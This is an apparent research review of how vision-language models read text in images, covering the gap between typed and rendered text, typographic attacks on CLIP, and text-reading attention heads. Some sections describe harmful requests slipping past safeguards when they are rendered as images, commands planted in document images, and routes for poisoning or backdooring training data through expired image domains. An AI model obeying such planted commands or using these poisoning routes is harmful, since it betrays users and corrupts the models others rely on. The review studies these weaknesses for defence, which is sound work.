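The modality gap is the difference between a model's performance on text shown as an image and its performance on the same text given as plain text. *Reading, Not Thinking* measured it for seven models on seven benchmarks, under five conditions. In three of them, the model received each question as plain text, as an image, or as an image with typed instructions. In the other two, it had to transcribe the image first, then answer either in the same reply or in a separate step where it received only its own transcript.

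Two of the benchmarks gave opposite results. For GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the researchers printed the problems in black on white. For QASPER, which asks about research papers, they used pages from the original PDFs.

| Model | GSM8K, typed | GSM8K, image | QASPER, typed | QASPER, image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95.8% | 96.5% | 51.9% | 77.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93.6% | 30.7% | 53.3% | 70.8% |
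| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 95.1% | 94.9% | 37.7% | 76.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 19.5% | 24.8% | 30.5% | 64.4% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 95.3% | 95.3% | 49.4% | 61.1% |
| InternVL3-8B | 78.0% | 42.5% | 44.0% | 54.4% |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.8% | 8.1% | not tested | not tested |

Only Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B lost much on GSM8K when the whole question was in the image. Qwen2.5-VL-32B lost almost nothing in that condition, but its score fell to 4.5% when the instructions were typed beside the image. A small change in the prompt can evidently affect the score more than whether the problem is typed or shown in the image.

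All six models tested on QASPER did better with page images than with typed text. The researchers attribute this to the resemblance between real PDF pages and the documents in the models' training data. But in their appendix, plain renderings of the same papers also beat typed text, by 19 points for GPT-5.2 and 34 for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which suggests that appearance explains only a small part of the gain. The size of the gain also depends on the scoring method. GPT-5 graded these answers, and when the researchers scored them by word overlap instead, GPT-5.2 gained 4 points rather than 25, and InternVL3-8B lost 5 rather than gaining 10.

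*Same Content, Different Answers* (Van Sprang, Samson et al., 2025) measured how often a model gives the same answer to a question presented as text, as an image of that text and as a mix of the two. It counted only questions that the model had transcribed perfectly. Across 15 models, answers matched on 6.6% to 90.7% of questions. The low end partly reflects weak models, since a model that is guessing will often give different answers. The high end is more informative, because GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 answered most of these questions correctly but still gave inconsistent answers to nearly one in ten.

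*VISTA-Bench* (2026), which covers more than 30 models, also reports a substantial gap, which widens as the printed text gets harder to read. Better text extraction narrowed the gap but did not close it. The direction of the gap can vary by task, even within one model. In *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025), Pixtral-12B recalled facts much better from typed prompts than from visual ones (83.4% against 45.0%), but counted better from visual ones (66.1% against 49.3%).

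### Missing working

Misreading explains little of the accuracy lost when GSM8K problems are presented as images. When Qwen3-VL-8B transcribed the images and then solved the problems from its own transcripts, it scored 94.8%, slightly above its score on the original typed problems. InternVL3-8B scored 87.9% using the same method.

*Reading, Not Thinking* attributes models' lower scores on questions shown as images to their skipping the working. Qwen3-VL-8B's replies to GSM8K problems averaged 617 characters for typed questions and 32 for images, which leaves room for little more than the answer. InternVL3-8B fits this explanation less well because it lost 35 points even though its replies were slightly longer for images than for typed problems (142 words against 131).

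The researchers also sorted 5,245 errors by type. Calculation errors made up 16.7% of errors on questions shown as images and 11.1% of errors on typed questions, as one would expect if the models skipped steps. But the difference was no longer significant when they compared image and typed questions within the same model and benchmark. They describe their evidence as not fully causal, which seems right.

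In support of the researchers' explanation, adding a printed request for step-by-step thinking to the GSM8K images raised Qwen3-VL-8B's score from 30.7% to 87.0% and InternVL3-8B's from 42.5% to 70.6%. It also raised Pixtral-12B's from 8.1% to 73.2%, but Pixtral had scored only 3.8% on typed problems, so models do not skip the working only when a problem appears in an image. The researchers report no run with the same request added to typed questions, so it remains unclear how much of the effect is specific to images.

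Typeface also shifted accuracy by up to 38 points, and a handwriting style lowered it the most. Yet when two of the models transcribed a sample of the handwritten questions, they got only about 1% to 6% of the words wrong, and transcription errors didn't predict wrong answers. Van Sprang and colleagues found that colour and resolution affected their results but typeface didn't. They used other typefaces and measured agreement between answers instead of accuracy, so the two findings may be compatible.

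The researchers' repair, which they call self-distillation, is the most useful result for thinking about training. They collected a model's own worked solutions to typed questions, kept the correct ones, and trained the model to produce the same solutions from images of the questions. Training on about 7,000 examples raised Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on printed GSM8K problems from 30.7% to 92.7%. The researchers updated only the language model and left the vision encoder frozen, so the encoder must already have been passing on the words, and the language model lacked practice in using them.

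The gap can also shrink because a model gets worse at typed questions. After Qwen3-VL-8B was trained on exam questions from MMLU, its gap on that benchmark shrank from 7.4 points to 0.5, mainly because its typed score fell from 78.4% to 72.2%. Its image score rose by less than a point.

*TokenSwap* (Hua, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a study of 42 models, gives the account some indirect support. It replaced words in exam questions with pictures of the things they name, and accuracy fell by 19.6 points on average. The drop was 10.1 points for reasoning models, which are trained to work through problems at length, and 25.5 for the others. Asking ordinary models to reason step by step didn't reliably narrow the gap. Accuracy fell much less when the pictures were replaced with images of the printed words. Most of the 19.6-point drop therefore comes from recognising pictures, so it is only weak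 evidence of how models use text in images.

### Printed passages that contradict what a model knows

In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) tested whether printed words can change an answer that a model would otherwise give. They used 13 models and two datasets, ConflictQA and NQ-Swap. They first asked each question five times without context and kept it only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then supplied a passage that supported a different answer, either as plain text or as an image of the same text. Unlike a photograph with a misleading label, the image of the passage contains no picture that could contradict the words.

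If $F_I$ and $F_T$ are the rates at which the model adopts the passage's answer in image and text form, the normalised gap is

$$G=100\times\frac{F_I-F_T}{F_I+F_T}$$

A positive value means the image had more influence than plain text. Nine of the 13 models had positive values on each dataset. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest, at 42.9 on ConflictQA. The published figures imply that it adopted the passage's answer about 53% of the time from an image and 21% from plain text. Most of the open models had values between -10 and 10. Many had little room for a larger difference. Qwen3-Omni, for instance, adopted the passage's answer about 85% of the time in either form.

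The preference became inconsistent when Lee and colleagues supplied two passages, one typed and one rendered, that contradicted both each other and the model. On ConflictQA, 8 of the 13 models switched which form they favoured when the order changed. Most of those models favoured whichever passage came last. Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of −69 when the typed passage was last and +74 when the image was. On NQ-Swap, six models switched, or seven if a sign in one of the appendix tables is correct.

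Illegible images can't explain this. When Lee and colleagues had three of the models transcribe the rendered passages, the transcripts scored between 98 and 100 out of 100 for overlap with the originals. How software prepares an image does matter. When Qwen2.5-VL received images cut up the way LLaVA, an older open model, cuts them, its gap on NQ-Swap went from +9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The opposite change barely affected LLaVA. The researchers don't report repeating the transcription check on the recut images, so poorer legibility could explain part of Qwen's shift.

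Printed words in images matter for training data because a model can treat them as evidence, sometimes as stronger evidence than typed words. If the robotics flyer named the wrong city, a model reading it might well repeat the mistake instead of using what it had already learned. Whether the model would still make the mistake without the flyer is a separate question.

### Where printed words enter the language model

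Typed words are available to a language model from its first layer, but the model has to extract printed words from image tokens that also encode colour, shape and layout. *Where Vision Becomes Text* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) looks for the layers where this extraction happens in five open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

They used photographs with signs, labels and screens, and made a copy of each with the text painted out. At each layer $\ell$ they computed the difference between the model's internal vectors for the two versions:

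$$\Delta h_\ell=h_\ell^{\text{original}}-h_\ell^{\text{painted}}$$

Differences from 315 images gave them a small set of directions $p_1,\dots,p_N$ along which the vectors change most when text is present. They then removed those directions while the model was answering questions,

$$h'_\ell=h_\ell-\sum_{i=1}^{N}(h_\ell\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

and recorded how much worse it read. A large drop means that the model's reading depends on those directions at that layer.

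In Qwen3-VL-4B, the largest drop was about 70 points, at layer 18 of 36. In Phi-4, the largest drop came a quarter of the way through the network, and in InternVL3.5-4B it came at the second layer. Steinberg and Gal suggest that the models' designs explain the difference. Phi-4 and InternVL3.5 insert all the visual information at the start, while Qwen3-VL adds it over several early layers and may identify the words only later.

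At layer 17 of Qwen3-VL-4B, a single direction accounted for 72.9% of the variation between original images and copies with the text painted over. In a control that painted over similar boxes without text, the figure was 12.3%, and removing the resulting directions barely reduced reading accuracy. The directions found by painting over text therefore reflect the text rather than damage from the painting.

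The signal's location is less certain than its existence. The most sensitive layer in Qwen3-VL-4B moved to layer 30 on one other benchmark and layer 4 on another, and the smallest Qwen model was most sensitive near its last layer. In InternVL3.5, removing the directions also cut accuracy on spatial questions from 69% to 25%, so the method damaged vision generally, not just reading. Removing them from Qwen3-VL-4B did little harm on other tasks and improved its counting from 91.4% to 95.7%. The study covers signs and labels but not dense documents.

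If printed words become usable only halfway through some models, fewer layers remain to connect them with stored facts. That might contribute to the modality gap, though nobody has shown that the gap is larger in models where the words become usable later.

### Protections when a document is an image

Developers test many safeguards with typed input, but the results don't predict well how those safeguards handle text in images. In a study by Lee and colleagues, three open models complied with harmful requests at a rate 11.6 percentage points higher, on average, when the request was in an image than when it was plain text. The paper's headline increase is lower, at 7 points, because it includes comparisons where part of the original request was already in an image.

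Models usually follow fewer of the commands planted in documents when they read the documents as images instead of plain text. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about documents that the models were told not to trust. Some documents contained a command meant to alter the reply. Every model followed fewer commands to add to or reformat its answer when the documents were page images. But Qwen3-VL-8B still followed 78% of the commands in images to replace its answer altogether, compared with 99% in plain text. The other five models followed almost none of the replacement commands in images.

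The protection also depended on how the team rendered the page. For two of the three models tested further, much of it disappeared when the team tried several commands instead of one. The protection left answers to ordinary questions about as good, but it lowered Qwen's scores by 38% on questions that required combining two parts of a document.

The models had often read the commands they didn't follow. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite could transcribe and correctly identify more than 90% of the printed commands to add to or reformat an answer, but carried out far fewer. In a test of the same kinds of command, Qwen followed 71% in the original plain text, 1% in page images, and 42% in OCR transcripts of those images. A system that transcribes documents before passing them to a model could therefore lose most of the protection that testers measured on page images.

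Experiments by Liu and colleagues suggest why typed and printed commands affect Qwen differently. When they stopped the rest of the model from attending to the tokens of a typed command, the model no longer followed it. Blocking the image tokens that covered a printed command had little effect, and the model stopped following the command only when they blocked the whole page. The vision encoder had already spread the command into tokens elsewhere on the page. Removing text from training images by deleting the image tokens at its location may therefore leave the words recoverable from neighbouring tokens. Covering the pixels before encoding, as T-MARS does for scoring, avoids this problem.

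### From use to learning

A model can't learn from print it can't read, and small print on a shrunken web image may be illegible to it. The modality gap may therefore partly predict what happens in training. If a model makes poor use of printed words, it may learn less from them than from plain text, and the text in scraped images would then matter less.

For legible print, the forecast runs into trouble. Suppose a printed word helps to predict a word in the caption. Let $r$ be how clearly the encoder passes on the printed word, and $a$ how strongly the language model uses it. A simple version of the loss, and of the pressure that training puts on $a$, is

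$$L=\log(1+e^{-ar}),\qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}=\frac{r}{1+e^{ar}}$$

When the model can't read the word ($r=0$), the pressure is zero. When it can read the word clearly ($r=1$) but ignores it ($a=0$), the pressure is 0.5, about ten times as high as when it already uses the word well ($a=3$). A large gap can therefore mean that a model has a lot to learn from printed words, if it can read them. The quick success of self-distillation is consistent with this.

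That calculation concerns how a model learns to use print. Reading well might even make a model less likely to store what the print says. If the flyer names its sponsor and the caption repeats the name, a model that reads well can copy the name from the image. Its loss is then already low, so training does little to link the sponsor with the conference in the model's weights. A model that reads badly can lower its loss only by memorising the link. The same holds for a fact that appears twice in a plain-text document.

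Text-only experiments also show a difference between using information in a prompt and learning it through training. Lampinen and Chaudhry (2025) report in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* that models can generally draw more flexible conclusions from information in the prompt than from the same information after fine-tuning on it. A model that answers questions perfectly with a document in its prompt may therefore learn little from training on that document.

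The causes of the gap between printed and typed text are another reason for caution. Models skip their working when they answer questions, and the tests that showed this used models already tuned to follow instructions. During pretraining on captions and web pages, a model doesn't write replies, so a gap caused by short replies has no obvious consequence at that stage. The direction of the gap also varies. Two models did worse with printed text than with typed text on GSM8K, six did better with printed text on QASPER, and printed text influenced Claude Sonnet 4.5 more than typed text did.

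Training studies that measure transfer disagree about which direction is easier. *MMKU-Bench* (2026) reports that updates to a model's knowledge carried over better from text to questions with images than the other way round. Wen and colleagues found the reverse with portraits and descriptions of invented people. They also found that recognition from descriptions kept improving after recognition from portraits was nearly perfect, as long as the model kept seeing new portraits. Neither study trained models on sentences printed in images, and the fact-editing experiments tested transfer only from typed questions to printed ones.

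## Typographic attacks as evidence about training data

A typographic attack adds misleading text to an image so that a model misjudges what the image shows. According to *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026), Goh, Cammarata and colleagues reported in 2021 that CLIP could classify an image by a wrong label written in it instead of by the object shown.

CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with a short caption for each possible category. Parrot captions teach the image encoder to match printed words with captions, so writing "taxi" beside a clock raises the photograph's score for "a photo of a taxi", sometimes above its score for "a photo of a clock".

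Such a failure is evidence about training because nobody programs an image encoder to read. The encoder must have learned from its data to connect letters with meanings, and to give them enough weight to outweigh the object. Resistance to an attack is harder to interpret, since a model might ignore the word because it recognizes the scene well or because it can't read.

### The SCAM photographs

*SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) provides the largest set of real photographs for testing typographic attacks. Nine people photographed objects in homes, shops and streets, each beside a sticky note with an unrelated handwritten word. The 1,162 photographs cover 660 object labels and 206 words.

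The researchers made two altered copies of each photograph. In one, they painted over the handwriting in the colour of the note. In the other, they replaced the handwriting with the same word in a digital typeface. The note is in all three versions, so a drop in accuracy comes from the word rather than from the note hiding part of the scene.

A CLIP model has to choose between the object's label and the written word. It gets a photograph right when

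$$s(I,T_{\text{object}})>s(I,T_{\text{word}})$$

where $s$ is again the CLIP score. Guessing would score 50%, so a model well below 50% follows the writing more often than the object. OpenAI's ViT-L/14, one of the original CLIP models, scored 99.1% with the writing painted over and 40.1% with the handwriting visible.

Across 99 image encoders, handwritten words lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points and digital words by 36. Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that digital attacks closely resemble real ones. The two versions gave the same outcome for about 85% of images, averaged over the encoders that did well on images without writing. But the digital words were clearly stronger, and which version is used affects what one can infer about filtering from the benchmark.

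### Models trained on differently filtered CommonPool data

Many of the 99 encoders share a design but differ in their training data. The most useful group is four ViT-L/14 models trained on versions of CommonPool. According to their labels, all four were trained on about 13 billion samples with the same batch size. A second group consists of smaller ViT-B/16 models trained on about 1 billion samples each. The table shows accuracy under attack.

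| Filter | ViT-L/14, handwritten | ViT-L/14, digital | ViT-B/16, handwritten | ViT-B/16, digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 68.6% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| CLIP score | 57.6% | 48.8% | 71.2% | 62.5% |
| LAION-style | 74.9% | 59.1% | 79.2% | 65.7% |
| DataComp | 60.4% | 53.0% | 80.1% | 69.5% |

With the writing painted over, all eight models scored between 97.5% and 99.5%.

With CLIP-score filtering, the larger model did 17 points worse on handwritten words and the smaller one nearly 18 points worse. This fits the painting-out experiments by Lin and colleagues, which suggest that a CLIP-score threshold favours parrot captions. Westerhoff and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, pointing out that the filter's scores came from OpenAI's ViT-L/14, which is itself highly vulnerable to typographic attacks.

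Three other filters support the idea that the CLIP score matters, rather than filtering in general. In the ViT-B/16 group, all three did slightly better than no filter on handwritten words. Basic filtering gave 90.1%, keeping captions that mention ImageNet categories gave 91.8%, and keeping images that resemble ImageNet gave 91.0%. DataComp's own selection combines the image filter with CLIP scores, and the model trained on it did worse than the unfiltered one at both sizes.

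The LAION-style filter also has a CLIP-score threshold, but its results fit less neatly. The larger model trained on its output did as well as the unfiltered model on handwritten words but 9.5 points worse on digital words. Results on two older sets of sticky-note photographs, PAINT and RTA-100, agree with the handwriting result. The LAION-style model beat the unfiltered one by 6 points on PAINT, which has only 110 images, and by less than 2 on RTA-100, which has 1,000.

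The choice of scoring model might explain some of this. LAION's builders scored English pairs with OpenAI's smaller ViT-B/32, which got 60.8% on the handwritten photographs, while ViT-L/14 got 40.1%. A scorer that gives less weight to writing might let in fewer parrot captions, but nobody seems to have tested that. The filters also differ in how much data they keep and how they treat languages.

The whole pattern could instead reflect how well the models read. In seven ViT-B/32 models trained on a smaller CommonPool for only 128 million samples, the handwriting attack changed accuracy by at most 2 points, whatever the filter. In the runs by Park and colleagues, CLIP models began to read only after about 200 million samples, so these seven models probably resisted the attack because they couldn't read the words.

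Vulnerability seems to grow with training. A ViT-B/16 trained on DataComp's selection scored 80.1% after about 1 billion samples, and another trained on a larger version scored 68.4% after about 13 billion. A CLIP-score filter might therefore increase vulnerability just because cleaner pairs help a model learn everything sooner, including how to read. The scores on images without writing can't rule this out, because they are too close to 100% to show which model had learned more.

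The vulnerability of OpenAI's own models is also hard to explain by CLIP-score filtering alone. They were among the most vulnerable encoders in the benchmark, but they were the first CLIP models, so Radford and colleagues had no established CLIP score with which to select their data. A ViT-L/14 trained on MetaCLIP's reconstruction of that dataset scored 57.7%, almost the same as the model trained on CLIP-filtered CommonPool.

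Each row of the table is also based on one training run per model size. With 1,162 photographs, the sampling error on a score near 75% is about 2.5 points either way, but this doesn't measure how much the score would change if someone trained the same model again. The benchmark shows that other choices can matter as much as the filter. On DataComp-1B, the standard ViT-L/14 scored 60.4%, and one trained with a recipe called CLIPA scored 72.6%. CLIPA saves computation by shrinking most of the training images, which would make small print illegible, but this may not explain the difference. On LAION-2B, a ViT-g/14 scored 69.3% after 12 billion samples, and another, trained with a larger batch, scored 61.9% after 34 billion.

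The evidence that CLIP-score filtering has an effect is still reasonably good, because the drop is large and appears at two model sizes and on both kinds of writing. The exact size of the effect is much less certain. The mechanism is also uncertain, because Westerhoff and colleagues report no count of text or parrot captions in the filtered pools.

### SigLIP and the design of the encoder

Model design affects the result even when the training data is the same. Among models trained on LAION-2B, ViT-B/32 scored 74.7% on the handwritten photographs and ViT-B/16 scored 69.2%. The number in each name is the width in pixels of the patches into which the encoder divides an image. Models with smaller patches were generally more vulnerable, possibly because smaller patches make letters easier to resolve.

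SigLIP models are more robust than most CLIP models. A SigLIP ViT-B/16 scored 81.4%, 12 points above the LAION-2B model of the same size. SigLIP replaces CLIP's contest between captions with a separate yes-or-no decision about each pair:

$$L_{ij}=\log\left(1+e^{-z_{ij}(\alpha s(I_i,T_j)+b)}\right)$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is 1 if image $i$ and caption $j$ belong together and −1 if they don't, and training adjusts $\alpha$ and $b$. A printed word that repeats the caption still raises $s$ for the matching pair and lowers the loss, so nothing obvious in the formula would lead a SigLIP model to ignore print.

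Google also trained SigLIP on its own dataset, WebLI, so SigLIP and a LAION-trained CLIP differ in both loss and training data. Westerhoff and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with four models trained on a single dataset, LAION-COCO-NLLB. The two SigLIP versions averaged 75.8% and the two CLIP versions 69.0%. But the developer of those models had attached a multilingual text encoder to existing image encoders, which had already been trained on different data. Nearly all of the gap also came from the larger pair, since the smaller SigLIP version beat its CLIP counterpart by only 1 point.

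A comparison within the SigLIP family hints that training data affects how models respond to typographic attacks. Two ViT-B/16 models use the same image size and loss, but one was trained on multilingual data. The multilingual model scored 89.7%, and the other scored 81.0%. English text in an image would match the caption less often in multilingual data, which could make a model rely less on that text. However, the models may differ in other ways, and the benchmark used only English attack words.

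### Words and logos that shift predictions

An attack word can work without naming the wrong category. In *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models*, Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues (2025) searched CC12M for unrelated words and graphics that change a model's answer. They collected about 87,000 candidates, removed text that spelled out a category name, and tested the rest on photographs of faces, aircraft and countries.

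They controlled for hidden detail more strictly than in earlier work, counting a success only when the model still classified the picture correctly with the same area masked. They also measured success on images that they had not used in the search. Success rates reached 90%. Plain words were the most effective, followed by logos containing words and then logos without words.

The successful words included "senors" for the category "senior", "katsu" for Japan and "K-POP" for South Korea. Qraitem and colleagues attribute such results to unintended correlations in web data, but some can be explained without them. A model that can read and connects katsu with Japan will shift towards Japan when it sees the word. "Senors" looks like "senior" to a model that reads imperfectly. Some graphics, such as brown logos for "brown hair", seem to work by visual resemblance.

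The search also limits what can be inferred about the training data, because among 87,000 candidates, some will push a model towards almost any category by accident of shape or spelling. The held-out images show that the effect is real for that model, but not that the training data contained the association. Showing that would require counting how often the word or logo appeared with the category in the data, and the paper gives no such counts.

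Qraitem and colleagues also conclude that curating the training data has minimal effect, which seems to contradict the CommonPool comparison. Their evidence is that a model trained on DataComp data was only slightly more robust than one trained on LAION. LAION's builders had already filtered their data by CLIP score, although Qraitem and colleagues describe it as uncurated. They therefore compared two filtered datasets, with no unfiltered pool as a baseline.

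Read that way, the two studies mostly agree. Westerhoff and colleagues' ViT-L/14 models scored 62.5% when trained on LAION-2B, about 67% on LAION-400M and 60.4% on DataComp's selection. These scores are fairly close, although DataComp is slightly worse here and slightly better in Qraitem and colleagues' study. The large gap is between the CLIP-filtered and unfiltered versions of CommonPool, which Qraitem and colleagues didn't test.

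The studies disagree about model size. Qraitem and colleagues found that larger encoders were more vulnerable to words in images, and suggest this is because larger encoders read text better. Westerhoff and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between size and accuracy under attack across their 99 encoders.

### Associations nobody planned

The best-documented link between incidental text and a training set comes from ImageNet, where some photographs in the "carton" category have Chinese watermarks. Li, Evtimov and colleagues showed in 2023 that models had learned to use the watermark as a sign of a carton. Qraitem and colleagues describe how a model could then label a picture with Chinese characters as a carton, regardless of what else was in the picture. Bykov and colleagues later found that text in other scripts, including Arabic and Hindi, also influenced predictions.

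The affected models ranged from ResNet-50, an image classifier, to CLIP. A classifier trained on category labels has no captions to match with the watermark. To associate the watermark with "carton", it only has to recognise a kind of mark that appears more often with that label than with others, whatever the characters mean. CLIP wasn't trained on ImageNet's labels, so it presumably learned the same association from the web, perhaps from sellers' product photographs.

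In the parrot-caption experiments, models learned almost nothing about reading from text that shared no word with its caption, but such text can still become a cue. If a sponsor printed the same slogan on thousands of robotics flyers, a model could learn to associate the slogan with robotics even if it never appeared in a caption. A check for words shared between image and caption would miss that association.

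Logos can have the same effect. For the earlier paper *SLANT* (Qraitem, Teterwak and colleagues, 2024), the same Boston University team collected about 87,000 logo images from CC12M and searched them for logos that changed a model's predictions. An Adidas logo on a photograph of a person made a model more likely to choose the adjective "greedy". The logo of an education programme caused a model to identify a parking meter as a traffic light.

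The team also tested three CLIP-based systems that classify memes as hateful or harmless, and found other logos that pushed all three towards "harmless". Accuracy in two of them fell almost to chance. Masking the logos before classification restored more of the lost accuracy than averaging over several crops did, partly because cropping could remove words that made a meme hateful.

The origin of these associations is less clear than in the carton case. The researchers think the education logo resembles a traffic light because of its colours, which would be a visual confusion rather than a learned link between a brand and an object. The logos that suggested "harmless" had no clear connection with the idea. That makes a hidden correlation in the data more plausible, but a search through tens of thousands of logos could also turn up arbitrary quirks of the model. One author removed logos that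 depicted the target, such as a drawing of a traffic light, but the researchers did not trace the remaining logos back to captions.

### Attention heads that carry the text

Several studies have looked for the parts of CLIP that let writing in an image override the object shown. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained two simple classifiers on the output of each layer, one to identify the object and one to identify the added word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word rose sharply in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the word classifier was right more than 99% of the time.

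The word reaches the encoder's summary of the image through attention heads, which are small units that each choose the patches from which to draw information. Hufe and colleagues added text to a known area of each image and measured the share of a head's attention that fell there:

$$\frac{\sum_{t\in\text{text}}A_t}{\sum_{t}A_t}$$

where $A_t$ is the attention to patch $t$. A few heads had much higher scores than the rest. The researchers then switched off the heads' contributions to the summary, starting with the highest scores, and kept each change that helped under attack without costing a full point of ordinary accuracy. They ended up removing between 4.5% and 10.1% of the heads, depending on the model.

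Accuracy rose by 9 to 31 points on sticky-note photographs. It fell by less than 1 point on ImageNet-100, a 100-category subset of ImageNet, and by at most 1.7 points on image sets of aircraft and food, but by 8 to 30 points on a test of recognising printed words.

The recovery shows that the original encoders had usually learned what the object looked like. They could recognise both the clock and the word, but the word influenced the result too much. A typographic failure is therefore weak evidence that text in the training images damaged a model's knowledge of objects, even though parrot captions lowered accuracy in controlled training runs.

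Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence, which ran a text detector on each image and blurred any text it found. On digitally added words, it beat their own method of switching off heads at every model size. It changed accuracy on ordinary ImageNet-100 images by no more than 0.3 points. However, the detector has to process every image, whereas switching off heads is a one-time change.

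One of the heads might also be useful for auditing. On unaltered ImageNet-100 images, its attention scores fell into two groups, and images in the high group contained incidental text such as watermarks and copyright tags. The scores separated original images from those with added words with an AUC of 0.887, and some of the originals the head appeared to misclassify did contain writing. A score like this could flag images for OCR, although nobody has measured how much small print it would miss.

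In the same study, information about added words was easier to extract from a CLIP model for X-rays than from one for skin lesions. Hufe and colleagues suggest that the X-ray model had seen many images with printed markers such as "R". But a heading in one of their figures gives the opposite result, and the two models differ in many ways besides the markers in their training images.

Later methods need less labelled data. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested random directions in each attention head's output to find heads that respond mainly to text. The search took less than a minute for each of five CLIP models. Reducing those heads' attention to the image raised accuracy under attack by about 8 to 36 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by less than 1%.

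The same group then trained a separate dictionary of features for each head. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a text feature typically responds to pictures that look nothing alike but contain similar words. Suppressing the heads dominated by such features improved results by up to 46.9% and reduced general accuracy by up to 1%. A refined version acts only when a head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on text-free images, which brings the accuracy loss on clean images close to zero.

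These results are for CLIP used as a classifier. When Liu and colleagues applied their earlier method to the vision encoders of Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Gemma 3, accuracy on questions about attacked images rose by less than 2 points on average. A classifier relies on one summary of the image, but these models pass information from every patch to the language model, so a word in the image can affect the answer through many more routes.

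### Scores of current vision-language models

Large vision-language models generally resist simple attacks much better than the original CLIP, but some resist them better than others. In tests by Westerhoff and colleagues, GPT-4o correctly identified the object in 96.8% of the photographs with handwritten text, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 91.1%. The open model LLaVA-1.6 scored 58.4% with a 7-billion-parameter language model and 84.9% with a 34-billion-parameter one. Both versions use the same OpenAI image encoder, which scored only 33.9% by itself, so a better language model can evidently compensate for some of the encoder's vulnerability. Adding a warning about typographic attacks to the prompt made little difference.

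Westerhoff and colleagues also trained a version of LLaVA with a CLIPA encoder that loses 25 points under attack when used alone, compared with 65 for the original encoder. This version was no better at resisting the handwritten words, and it did worse on other benchmarks. Encoder scores are therefore an unreliable guide to how a complete vision-language model will behave, which weakens any inference from the model's failures to the encoder's training data.

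Lu and colleagues tested newer models on the same photographs and on two other sets. In SceneTAP, the misleading text fits naturally into the scene. In SELF, a vision-language model chose wording likely to mislead.

| Model | SCAM, handwritten | SceneTAP | SELF |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1% | 86.8% | 54.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9% | 72.3% | 11.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7% | 71.9% | 17.1% |
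| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7% | 59.3% | 4.5% |

The harder sets also contain different questions, so not every lost point is due to the text. Still, a model that nearly always ignores a stray word on a sticky note may follow a more plausible word.

Lu and colleagues altered the added text in 600 attacked images to find out what drives the errors. Two models averaged 57.1% accuracy on the attacked images and 88.9% on clean ones. Changing the text's font, contrast or sharpness without changing its meaning raised accuracy to only 64.6%. Removing the text or changing its meaning raised it to 86.6%, so the models were mostly responding to what the words meant.

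Their defence replaces text that could influence the answer with irrelevant words. It makes two differently edited copies of the image and changes the model's answer only if both copies lead to the same new one. This corrected 68% to 75% of the errors the attacks caused. But with the defence in place, Qwen2.5-VL kept only about 80% of its original score on ordinary questions that require reading.

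The wording of a test's question also affects how models rank. *Shift-Reliance Alignment* (2026) asked 30 models whether the object was present and whether the thing named on the sticky note was present. The best, Qwen3-VL-8B, was wrong 11.5% of the time on the handwritten photographs. The study also measured how much each model relied on text by adding captions that denied the object was there. That measure predicted the sticky-note results in the wrong direction, so a single score can't represent a model's general tendency to rely on text.

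More recent models still have weaknesses on other tasks. *Typographic Attack Against VLM-based AI-generated Image Detection* (2026) tested several model families, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, and found that added text substantially affected judgements of whether an image was real or AI-generated. Instructions had more effect than random text of the same length, which again suggests that meaning matters. There don't seem to be published SCAM results for the strongest models of late 2026.

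Current models also don't always read the same text people do. For *Sorry Robot, Happy Human*, İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues (2026) made 300 images in which one phrase appears in sharp outlines and another in soft shading in the same space. People read both phrases completely in 96% of the images. At 512 pixels, GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 usually transcribed the outlined phrase but almost never the shaded one. At 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the same models read the shaded phrase almost perfectly.

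The test concerns reading, not misjudged objects, and its images are unusual. Developers routinely resize training images, so an audit that runs OCR on the original files may find different words from those the model could have learned.

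## Poisoning experiments and tests for poisoned images

A typographic attack leaves a finished model's weights unchanged, so the error disappears when the writing is removed from the image. Data poisoning alters the training examples, so it can affect everyone who uses the trained model, including people who upload clean images. Poisoning can make a model misjudge one chosen image, or it can plant a backdoor that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer for any image containing a particular trigger.

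Most work on misleading text in images tests models that have already been trained. *Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models* (2025), for example, tested models on a picture of a tiger with instructions printed on it. All the models could read the instructions, but only the larger ones followed them. *Trust Before Fusion* (2026) includes false written labels among the ways to poison a collection of images that a model searches before answering, but the model is not trained on that collection.

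### Who controls the image, the caption and the page

To poison a web dataset, an attacker has to get something into it, and different people control different parts of an example.

| Person | Image | Caption | Surrounding text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a web page, before the crawl | Yes, if the author also hosts it | Yes | Yes |
| Owner of a site whose images other pages embed | Yes | No | No |
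| Buyer of an expired image domain, after the dataset's release | Yes, for later downloads | No | No |
| Publisher of a ready-made training set | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The third row exists because many datasets store captions or paragraphs but only the addresses of the images. Anyone who trains on such a dataset has to download the images months or years after the dataset's builders looked at them. In the meantime, some domain registrations lapse, and a new owner can serve any image at the old address.

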